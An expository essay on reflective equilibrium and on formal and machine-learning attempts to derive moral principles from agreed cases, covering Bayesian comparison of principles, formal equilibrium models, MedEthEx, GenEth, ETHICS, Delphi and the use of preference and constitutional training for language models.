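- If the complex principle is true, all 20 verdicts are right, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰.
- If the simple principle is true, 18 are right and two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1².

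Dividing the first by the second cancels out the 18 verdicts on which the principles agree and leaves (0.9/0.1)², so the evidence favours the complex principle by 81 to 1. If each verdict has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1.

Which principle is more likely to be true also depends on how likely each was before we looked at the verdicts. By Bayes's rule, we multiply the prior odds of the two principles by the ratio of how probable the verdicts are under each.

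| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Evidence for the complex principle | If the simple one began 10 times as likely | If the simple one began 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 361 to 1 | Complex wins, 36 to 1 | Complex wins, 3.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 81 to 1 | Complex wins, 8.1 to 1 | Simple wins, 1.2 to 1 |
| 30% | 5.4 to 1 | Simple wins, 1.8 to 1 | Simple wins, 18 to 1 |

So the less we trust our intuitions about cases, the more our prior confidence in simplicity matters. Beckstead applies this to a philosopher torn between the doctrine of double effect, which treats intending harm as worse than foreseeing it, and a more complicated theory, like Kamm's, that fits intuitions better. If she comes to think intuitions are less reliable than she had supposed, she should move towards the simpler doctrine.

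The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but moral errors often aren't. Beckstead's example is a compass that someone has fixed in a direction it once happened to point. Taking more readings won't help, because they all share the same fault. If the two verdicts that the simple principle misses come from a single prejudice, so that both are right or both are wrong, they count as one, and the ratio at 10 per cent falls from 81 to 9. Ten variations on one counterexample may therefore add very little to it.

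Verdicts also differ in how reliable they are. If the two missed verdicts were as secure as the one against punishing an innocent man, we might give each only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the ratio would be 9,801 to 1. Beckstead thinks philosophers reject good theories too readily because of a few counterexamples, but he accepts that some counterexamples are strong enough to justify rejecting a theory. For example, average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, implies that we can improve a hell by adding people whose suffering is slightly less terrible than everyone else's.

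For Principles A and B the ratio is exactly 1 to 1. A thousand more verdicts on which they agree would leave it there.

### Why expect morality to be simple?

One reason to favour the simple principle is the number of possible rivals. Suppose the complex principle is the simple one with exceptions for the two cases it does not fit. There are 190 ways to pick two exceptions from 20 cases. If we think the simple principle is as likely as all the two-exception versions combined, and have no reason to prefer one version to another, each version starts out 190 times less likely than the simple principle. With a 10 per cent error rate, the judgments are 81 times more likely under the complex principle, so the odds still favour the simple one by 190 to 81.

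This is a good argument against exceptions added only to match the verdicts, but it is much weaker against an exception that has its own explanation. The exception for people who have chosen not to know about their inherited diseases is one example, and someone could have proposed it before seeing any verdicts.

Scientists also prefer simple curves because such curves have often predicted new observations well. Ethics has no comparable record, because we can check a principle's predictions only against further moral judgments. A hospital may have reason to adopt a simple rule because its staff can remember it, but that is no evidence that the rule is true.

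Two people could agree on all 20 verdicts, and on how often such verdicts are wrong, and still reasonably choose different principles because they have different views about what morality is like. Someone who thinks that ordinary people must be able to learn and teach moral rules will expect few of them, while a pluralist like Marino will expect more. Beckstead doesn't try to settle this, and he mentions that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical about simplicity in ethics.

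### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

We can use Bayes's rule to compare principles, but not to decide when to give up a verdict that conflicts with the principle we choose. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model that does both. It starts from a fixed list of sentences about some topic, the negation of each, and a record of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contradict each other in less obvious ways. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as her principles.

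The model scores her position on three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Account is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. It equals 1 − (p/n)², where n is the number of sentences, not counting negations, and p is a total of penalties. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to p, and each implication on which she has no view adds 0.3.
- Systematicity is how much the theory implies for the number of principles it uses. With k principles and m implications, it equals 1 − ((k − 1)/m)².
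- Faithfulness is how far she has kept her initial commitments. The formula is the same as for account, but p now goes up by 1 for each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

Her total score is a weighted average of the three. The procedure holds her commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest total, then holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest total. It repeats these two steps, breaking ties at random, until neither changes anything. The total never falls and there are finitely many positions, so the procedure always stops.

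Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example in which someone begins with three verdicts. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley. The example includes only one other sentence, the general principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one. This principle implies the first and third verdicts but contradicts the second.

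She could adopt this principle or treat her three verdicts as three separate principles. The table gives the scores at the first step, when her faithfulness is still 1. The weights are for account, systematicity and faithfulness, in that order.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Total with weights 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general principle | 0.89 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.926 |
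| The three verdicts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.909 | 0.946 |

With the first set of weights, which Freivogel used, she adopts the general principle and then gives up the verdict that the bystander may divert the trolley. With the second set, she keeps all three verdicts and rejects the principle. She stops at a total of 0.950, although the position she rejected would have scored 0.994 by the same weights. To reach that position she would have to change her theory and her commitments together, and the procedure lets her change only one at a time.

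The first result is a reason to be wary of relying on the model, since most people in every country that Awad and colleagues studied accepted diverting the trolley. The problem is mainly that the list includes only one general principle, and the model can compare only the principles people give it. If we add the principle that killing one person to save five is permissible unless the plan uses the victim, that principle implies all three verdicts and ranks first with either set of weights.

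It doesn't solve Goodman's problem either. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping grue-like words off the list, but somebody must already know which words those are. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) point out a related flaw in the measure of systematicity. Any theory with a single principle gets the full score of 1, however little it implies, so "A doctor may not tell a curious neighbour" would count as just as systematic as Principle A.

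### Where different people end up

If the method pointed to a single principle, people who followed it carefully should reach the same position. Beisbart and colleagues found a simple case in which even one person could reach different positions from the same initial commitments. Those commitments equally supported two incompatible principles. Both principles led to the best possible score, and a random choice decided between them.

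Freivogel tested how common this is by running the procedure from 26,000 starting points, with seven sentences and randomly generated arguments. He looked for full equilibria, in which the total score is the highest possible and the theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else. About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium, and about three-quarters of those (10,440) led to exactly one.

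Two people with different initial commitments did much worse. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27 per cent) shared it. Their views did become more compatible, since only 7 per cent of pairs started with jointly consistent commitments, while 31 per cent of the pairs of end points were jointly consistent. Part of this improvement came from removing contradictions within each person's views, because someone who contradicts herself can't be consistent with anyone else.

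The share of pairs that reached the same end point depended considerably on the weights. It was 34 per cent when Freivogel gave systematicity a weight of 0.55, and 15 per cent when he gave it 0.10 and put most of the weight on account and faithfulness. People who care more about having a neat theory are more likely to agree, presumably because there are fewer neat theories to choose from, but that is no evidence that the theory they agree on is true.

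Critics have also said that the method can justify anything. Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but only about 22 of these equilibria were different. He concluded that the method rules out most positions without singling out one. But in all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. This result matters more for a contested case, because it means that some starting point supports telling the brother and another supports silence.

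These figures probably make convergence look harder than it is, because they assume random starting points, while two real doctors who disagree about the brother already share many verdicts. But as Freivogel acknowledges, using only seven sentences may make convergence look easier than it is, because longer lists leave more room for ties.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who consider one case at a time, as philosophers usually do. Each case has five features that are either present or absent. A principle consists of a central example and a limit on how many features can differ from that example before a case is no longer covered. A doctor might take the threatened woman's case as her central example and also accept any case that differs from it in one feature.

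When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a simulated person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new central example or change the limit. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made it easy for each person to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult for a group to reach the same one. People could diverge even if they began with the same principle and shared intuitions, because they dealt with conflicts differently. No one in the model can reconsider a decided case, so early cases restrict every later change. That probably exaggerates the divergence, though the experiments on philosophers suggest that the order of cases affects real people too.

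In a later model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let people tell one another their verdicts. *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) reports that groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on the same principle. Real communities may well come to agree this way, but agreement is weaker evidence for the principle when people reach it by following one another.

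Freivogel and Cacean compared four versions of the model and found that none was best overall. Full equilibria were fairly rare, and the results depended heavily on the weights and the starting conditions. In the two versions that use unsquared penalties instead of squared ones, the best positions always have a theory that matches the commitments exactly if account has more weight than faithfulness, while the person keeps every initial commitment if faithfulness has more. So a slight change in the weights can determine whether a principle can ever overturn a settled verdict, and nobody has shown which weights are right.

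### Thagard's network of constraints

The philosopher Paul Thagard had already proposed a different way to calculate coherence. He treated beliefs as points in a network. A positive link joins two beliefs that support each other, and we satisfy it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative link joins two beliefs that conflict, and we satisfy it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent set of beliefs is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight.

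To apply this to the doctor, we can link Principles A and B positively to each of the three settled verdicts and negatively to each other. We link "she may tell the brother" positively to A and negatively to B. If the negative link between A and B has a weight of 5 and every other link has a weight of 1, accepting A and telling the brother scores 10, with 3 from the settled verdicts, 5 from the link between the principles and 2 from the links to the brother's case. Accepting B and staying silent also scores 10.

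Thagard's method therefore finds the same tie. Its main advantage is that we can add any kind of belief to the network, including theories about why confidentiality matters, and see whether the additions break the tie. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, mention that Levent Yilmaz and colleagues used Thagard's theory in work towards an artificial ethical adviser. Beisbart and colleagues object that such models don't distinguish a person's commitments from the theory meant to account for them. Thagard's network also has no separate measure of how far someone has moved from her starting views. He did give some beliefs, such as observations, extra weight, but someone has to set the weights with or without a separate measure.

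### Two ways to break a tie

Dworkin chooses whichever surviving principle has the greater moral appeal. This deals with grue-like principles better than entrenchment does. No one can explain why a patient's secrets should matter more after 2040, so a principle on which they do has no appeal, whatever words we use to state it. Choosing by moral appeal would also have worked against the entrenched word "servant".

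It works less well when both principles have some appeal. One person may favor A because it protects people who can't protect themselves, and another may favor B because it lets patients trust their doctors. This happened over assisted suicide, when the Supreme Court and the six philosophers drew different principles from the same precedents. People may also count the contested case twice. If A appeals to someone mainly because it lets the doctor tell the brother, she can't use that appeal to show that the doctor may tell him. Dworkin would say that one side may still be right, but each side's reasons may be ones the other already rejects.

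Hurley's answer is to look for new settled cases on which the rival principles disagree, which in the earlier calculation means evidence whose ratio isn't 1 to 1. With a 10 per cent error rate, the case of the neighbour above the faulty boiler favours A over B by 9 to 1, and the case of the marrow donor favours B over A by the same amount. Principle C, which allows a breach of confidence only to warn someone of danger, fits both cases, so together they favour it over each of the others by 9 to 1. That slightly overstates the support for C, because we designed it to fit those two cases.

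A fairer test is a case that wasn't used to design C. Suppose someone who still opposes telling the brother accepts C but adds an exception for dangers that come from a person's own body. This version also fits all five verdicts. Now imagine that a patient and his friend went abroad together and had the same type of pacemaker fitted. The patient's doctor discovers that this type is about to fail, but the patient wants to keep the trip secret and forbids the doctor to tell the friend. The danger is inside the friend's own body, yet most people would probably want her to warn him. If so, C passes the test and the version with the exception fails.

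The opponent can narrow the exception to hereditary diseases. Then every case that separates the two versions involves a hereditary disease, and people may disagree about all of them. Folke Tersman, a philosopher who defends reflective equilibrium, concedes a general form of this difficulty, as Brun and colleagues explain. He thinks we should leave out judgments that equally competent people dispute. But with fewer judgments, it is more likely that several principles will fit them.

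Once the useful cases run out, we have to ask, as Dworkin would, whether there is any moral reason for the exception. The opponent might say that a hereditary disease reveals something about the whole family, or that learning of it can change how a person thinks about his entire life. Unless she has a reason of this kind, her exception is no better than the one for brothers. If she has one, we can look for other cases where the same reason would matter, such as a patient who has discovered that his brother has a different father.

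## Programs that learn moral judgment from agreed examples

Computer scientists have used programs to follow much the same three steps as the philosophers. They collect cases on which people agree, have a program find what the verdicts have in common, and apply the result to new cases. Some programs produce a principle that people can read and dispute, while others produce only verdicts. If two doctors disagree about telling the brother, a program that only gives verdicts might correctly predict what most people would say, but neither doctor would learn why she should change her mind.

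### A rule learned from four cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began with a program that applied a simple form of utilitarianism by adding up pleasure and displeasure. They wanted a theory closer to ethicists' intuitions, because adding up pleasure can favour killing one person to save several. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their later program, MedEthEx, which advises health workers when a competent adult refuses a treatment that his doctor recommends. The program addresses only whether the doctor should accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

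An ethicist scores both options on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Improving the patient's life | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Respecting his autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

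The ethicists' verdict is that the doctor should accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own.

Accepting a refusal can cause no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it can cost the patient no benefit, some benefit or a large one. His decision is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 18 possible cases, and the team trained MedEthEx on four of them. Besides the antibiotic case, they used these:

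- A patient refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A patient whose facial growth has made him an outcast refuses safe surgery, apparently because he is depressed. The doctor should try again.

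MedEthEx used inductive logic programming to search for conditions that hold for every correct choice and for no incorrect one. It found four sets of conditions, and one option is preferable to the other if it meets all the conditions in any one set. The numbers below are the smallest allowed differences between the options' scores.

| | Preventing harm | Improving life | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
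| First set | Any | Any | 3 |
| Second set | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Third set | 1 | Any | −2 |
| Fourth set | Any | 3 | −2 |

Accepting the antibiotic refusal meets the first set. In plain words, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

The rule also covered the other 14 cases. Anderson and colleagues took this as support for Rawls's method, and for the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. But the four training cases don't favour Ross's view, because a rule that treats harm and benefit exactly alike also fits them. Such a rule could count 1 for some harm and 2 for severe harm, do the same for lost benefit, and add the two numbers. Under this rule, doctors should challenge any refusal that isn't fully autonomous if the total is at least 2.

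The two rules disagree about only one of the 18 cases, in which the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm but no loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues count challenging the patient as correct in that case, so the support for Ross depends on a verdict that MedEthEx wasn't trained on. They acknowledge that other sets of conditions could also have covered all the cases.

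The scores given to the program already determine much of its answer. The ethicists treated the refusal based on rumours as less than fully autonomous because it relied on false information, but they didn't treat the religious refusal of antibiotics that way. Someone who thinks the religious belief is equally false might score the two refusals alike, and under the learned rule the doctor should then challenge both. MedEthEx did learn a principle, but people who disagree about this patient probably disagree about the scores, and the principle doesn't help them decide what the scores should be.

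### Finding the fault in a rule

A later program, GenEth (Anderson and Anderson 2014), has no fixed list of duties. Ethicists name the relevant features as they enter cases. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist must name another feature or use a finer scale. Marino's case consistency requires nearly the same of people.

One of the questions they gave GenEth was when a car should take control from its driver. They entered six cases. The car should not take over when a driver changes lanes to avoid an object, for example, but it should when a driver is about to hit someone and hasn't braked. The resulting rule prefers an option if it does better than the alternative at any one of these:

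- keeping the car in its lane
- avoiding a collision
- preventing imminent harm to people

Two further clauses deal with speeding and the driver's autonomy.

Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would steer the car back. Under the rule, taking over is preferable because it does better at keeping the car in its lane, but leaving the driver in control is also preferable because it does better at preventing harm. Because the rule is readable, anyone can find this fault by working through it by hand. A seventh case would probably correct it, and Anderson and Anderson expected more cases to refine the rule.

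In a test of GenEth's rules, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four areas and agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. This result is weaker than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and the figure is 85 per cent without those answers. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about patients who refuse treatment, the only subject MedEthEx covered.

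Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That is a sensible limit for a car, but it means the Andersons use agreed cases to decide other cases people would probably agree on anyway.

### Weights for individuals and groups

In "A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making" (2018), Richard Kim and colleagues used verdicts from the Moral Machine to find weights instead of rules. Their model gives each player a weight for each feature of the possible victims, such as being young. The weights add up to a value for each group of victims, and the bigger the difference in value, the more likely the player is to save the higher-valued group. If the difference is 2, the probability of saving that group is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent.

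The model is hierarchical and treats each player's weights as variations on those of a larger group. When a player has made only a few choices, her estimated weights stay close to the group's average, and they move away from it as she makes more. Kim and colleagues could therefore describe both the group's shared values and, from limited data, a person's own values.

Weights are easy to read, but they don't by themselves justify the judgments they predict. A positive weight on social status would predict the players' preference for executives over homeless people very well, but it would not be a reason to share that preference.

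Fixed weights can't represent every pattern of judgment either. Let h, b and a be the weights for preventing harm, improving life and respecting autonomy in MedEthEx's cases. Accepting the antibiotic refusal scores higher than challenging it only if 3a > 4h + 4b, that is, h + b < 0.75a. Challenging the cancer patient scores higher than accepting the decision only if 2h + 2b > 2a, that is, h + b > a. No positive weights can satisfy both. We could solve this by scoring a fully autonomous decision much higher than +2, but then the moral verdict would depend on the choice of scale.

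### Scores on clear-cut cases

Other researchers trained neural networks on far more cases and asked only for verdicts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality that excluded dilemmas. Online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote short scenarios, other workers labelled them again, and the team removed those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. The team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement.

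The ETHICS dataset labels breaking into a building as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it. Even these judgments are not quite universal, since annotators in India agreed with about 94 per cent of the labels for everyday morality.

Hendrycks and colleagues also made a harder test by removing examples that a model could get right from superficial cues. Separately, they collected about 1,000 scenarios on which Reddit users were split, to see whether a model would be less certain about them. The last column below gives the chance that a model was less certain about a randomly chosen disputed scenario than about a randomly chosen clear one.

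| Model | Everyday morality, ordinary test | Everyday morality, hard test | Less certain about the disputed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 69% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 56% |

The fall on the hard test suggests that the models relied heavily on cues, though some of the fall comes from the filtering itself, which tends to keep examples that models get wrong. The last column matters more for contested cases. Even when a model was right on nine out of ten clear cases, its output gave little sign that a case was one that divided people.

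RoBERTa-large also learned to rank situations by how pleasant they are. It ranked winning $100,000 as slightly more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. Nobody could hold a principle about well-being that gives those rankings, so the model had evidently learned which phrases go with pleasant situations instead.

These early scores soon rose. By 2022, Joshua Albrecht and colleagues had a language model that did better than people on part of ETHICS. But the team could reverse such models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important, as *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) recounts. After that, a high score on ETHICS was no longer good evidence that a model had learned anything like a principle.

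### Delphi

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that answers questions about everyday conduct with short verdicts such as "it's rude". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white Americans doing paid tasks online. Delphi could often adjust to context. Its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

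On examples held back from training, Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on judgments of this kind. An older model, GPT-3, improved from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when given a few dozen examples, so some of Delphi's lead may have come from training on the sort of answer the test required. GPT-4 is also several generations old now.

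The public soon tried Delphi on stranger cases than its test contained. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but objected to $15 billion. Delphi also gave visitors racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

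Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3 per cent of these statements overall, and in about 6 per cent of those that mentioned people's wealth or class. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the errors may therefore have been accurate descriptions of an unjust world. If so, those answers still confused the rights people have with the rights others respect, which is a basic mistake about what a right is.

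In *A word on machine ethics*, a direct rebuttal, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to the whole project of automating moral judgment. They thought that machine ethics should concentrate on current and near-future uses of technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability. Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi predicts people's judgments and does not lay down moral truth. That answers the charge that they were setting up an oracle, but it describes their use of Delphi less convincingly, since they also had it choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories. When a prediction decides which sentence appears, it serves as a standard, and someone should be able to defend it.

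They also present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure, but Delphi carries out only part of that procedure. Rawls wanted judges who knew the facts and had heard everyone concerned, whereas Delphi relied on workers who labelled thousands of short phrases. More importantly, Rawls collected verdicts to find principles that a person could apply deliberately, and Delphi provides no such principles.

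Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi lacks principles that could correct people's shared prejudices, so they built an experimental hybrid that combines Delphi with explicit rules. It splits an act into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part and on several rewordings, and adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill". It then searches for the set of verdicts that violates the fewest logical constraints, much as Thagard's network searches for the most coherent set of beliefs. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", Delphi's positive verdict on achieving a greater good conflicts with the rule against killing, and the hybrid classifies the act as wrong. A user can inspect this reasoning and see which rule mattered. But the team chose the rules, so the hybrid provides no way to justify them from agreed cases.

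### Which cases count as alike

Dworkin argued that analogies are useless without a view about which similarities matter. A program that learns moral judgment has the same difficulty, because it extends verdicts from known cases to others that are similar by its own measure. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, determined what happens when that measure differs from people's.

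In the simplest example, a program knows the moral scores of two acts, y₁ and y₂, and has to predict the score of a third. If the known acts have a similarity of r to each other and each has a similarity of s to the new act, the prediction is s(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + r). If both known acts are thefts with a score of −2, r is 0.5, and people would put s at 0.6, the prediction using their value of s is −1.6.

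| Program's measure of similarity | Predicted score for the new act |
|---|---|
| Same as people's | −1.60 |
| Puts s at 0.2 instead of 0.6 | −0.53 |
| Puts r at 0.9 instead of 0.5 | −1.26 |

Mistakes about how a new case resembles the settled cases harm a program's judgments more than equally large mistakes about how the settled cases resemble each other. So a program can agree with us about every settled case and still judge new cases in ways we would reject.

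In experiments using people's judgments of 50 acts, Wynn and colleagues found that programs whose similarity judgments were closer to people's learned human values faster and made fewer harmful choices while learning. Matching people's sense of similarity helps predict what they will accept, but that sense may be prejudiced. For example, the courts that refused to warn servants about tuberculosis would have thought it obvious that a live-in carer was more like a maid than like a lodger.

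### Telling a principle from a pattern

A system trained on the settled cases about medical secrets may get them all right because it has learned Principle C, which lets a doctor breach confidence to warn someone of danger. Or it may have learned to approve a breach whenever the description mentions a threat to life. The marrow donor case distinguishes these possibilities, because a stranger's life is at stake but giving the stranger's family the donor's name is not a warning. Rewording the cases would be a second test, since a verdict based on Principle C should change only when the danger or the warning changes.

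Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgment with arithmetic to explain why predicting people's verdicts is not enough. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems would reproduce their common mistakes, so we wouldn't say it could do arithmetic. The comparison is fair, but we can check a sum without asking what people think, and ethics has no equally independent check. They therefore looked at reasoning as well as verdicts. They asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Hundreds of other people then compared the answers in pairs.

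On 12 published cases, no model did worse than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did better at identifying what mattered. The researchers then wrote new cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, three of the six models did worse than the ordinary people at identifying what mattered, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score implying that its answer would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary person's.

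The researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer, which favoured the humans. They did this in both experiments, though, so it doesn't explain why the models lost their advantage. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on the new cases, which is more puzzling. Either their training doesn't help with such cases or the people comparing the answers didn't recognise when it had helped. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

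Another test is whether a system's verdicts follow the principles it states. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in "Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?" (2024). They gave each model a questionnaire about which values matter in general, then asked it to judge particular acts that violated those values. Each model was reasonably consistent within the questionnaire and within the cases, but the values it endorsed in general often did not match its verdicts.

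Shomik Jain, Dana Calacci and Ashia Wilson (2024) found a similar gap in a practical setting. They showed three language models videos from home security cameras and asked whether to call the police. The recommendations did not correspond to whether a crime was taking place, and they varied with the neighbourhood's racial make-up. No one would state a principle that made racial make-up a reason to call the police, so the models seem to have absorbed this pattern from their training data.

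Neither study's cases were chosen because people dispute them, and companies have since replaced the models tested in both. People also fail to follow the principles they profess, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that a system has no principles. Even a system that passed all these tests might be following a bad principle, since a consistent racist would pass them too.

### Who gets the kidney

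A surgeon told the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg about a call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive the kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a program to help in such situations. It would use machine learning, but only on features that people can recognise as reasons:

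1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not count.
2. Clarify the list, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new participants.
3. Describe pairs of patients whose features conflict, and let participants choose one or flip a coin.
4. Train a program to predict each participant's choices from the features.
5. Estimate how each participant would choose without ignorance, confusion or bias.

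In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency and the likelihood of success should count and that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and how many children or elderly relatives depend on the patient.

The last step sets this proposal apart from Delphi, which predicts the judgments people actually make, mistakes included.

| Source of error | How to measure its effect |
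|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give some participants more information and see whether their choices change |
| Confusion | Describe patients by three, six or nine features and see whether the weight of any feature changes |
| Bias | Hide features such as race, then check whether others, such as postcode, bring them back in |

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they haven't tested all of these methods and admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a good response to context. Having five children may count in favour of a patient until we learn that he was convicted of child abuse. If a participant stops giving weight to the children once she sees more features, she may be thinking more clearly, as Dancy's holism would lead us to expect.

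The correction for bias also depends on what participants already regard as bias. It works for race in a modern survey, but in the eighteenth-century port where people owned slaves, most townspeople would have listed race among the features that should count, so the program would not have corrected their prejudice.

Still, the proposal comes closer to justification than Delphi does, because it lets us compare the principles people state with the features that influence their choices. Suppose a surgeon says that past drinking shouldn't matter, but the model shows that she regularly passes over former drinkers. She then has to change either her principle or her choices, which is how reflective equilibrium is supposed to work. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want her to treat a disagreement with the program as a reason to stop and think, or to consult a colleague. That seems right, because the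 disagreement is evidence that she has made a mistake by her own standards. But it can't show why those standards are fair to a patient who was denied a kidney because he has no children.

### Moral values and the rest

Most of these projects try to teach moral values first and leave other values for later. Some philosophers object that this order makes sense only if a system can learn moral values separately and then learn how to weigh them against humour, prudence or good manners. Values also change one another's force, which is Dancy's holism applied to whole kinds of value. For example, a joke may be funnier because its target deserves it, or crueller because he doesn't. A system that learned about cruelty but not humour would then misjudge both.

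The objection is right about how values interact, but it applies less to these systems than it seems to. MedEthEx scores the patient's quality of life as well as respect for his choices. Delphi's training data cover manners and prudence as well as morality, and its verdicts include "it's rude" and "it's dangerous". A system that learns from verdicts on whole situations can learn some of the interactions between values without being taught each value separately.

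The objection is stronger where people agree about the values involved but not about what to do. Two people can agree that a joke is funny and that it will hurt someone, and still disagree about whether to tell it. More accurate labels for humour and harm won't resolve their disagreement. Developers of a system that has to respond to such jokes must either decide how much hurt is acceptable for the sake of a good joke or let each user decide.

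## Cases and written principles in training language models

Companies that train large language models face thousands of versions of the question about the hurtful joke. Like Rawls, they work from judgments about particular cases and written principles, but they often collect the judgments and write the principles separately.

### Rankings and constitutions

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, so it can imitate cruel or false writing as easily as any other kind. Developers usually correct this in part with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method outlined in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025). People rank several answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings by scoring each answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get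 high scores.

Each ranking is a judgment about a case, and neither the rater nor the reward model needs a stated principle. Preference training therefore has much the same strengths and weaknesses as Delphi. A model can learn distinctions that nobody has managed to write down, but when it gets a new case wrong, there is no rule to inspect. Neuman (2026) adds in *Justice After Identity* that training a system to win the approval of a pool of raters doesn't make it just.

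In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write the principles and a model does much of the judging. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace many human rankings.

Suppose the constitution includes "protect people's privacy unless disclosure would prevent serious harm". A model can use this principle to judge an answer about the brother who may have a hereditary disease, even if no one has ranked answers to such a question. Anyone who objects can read the principle and dispute it. But the model still has to decide how serious the harm must be, and whether it matters that the danger comes from the brother's own genes.

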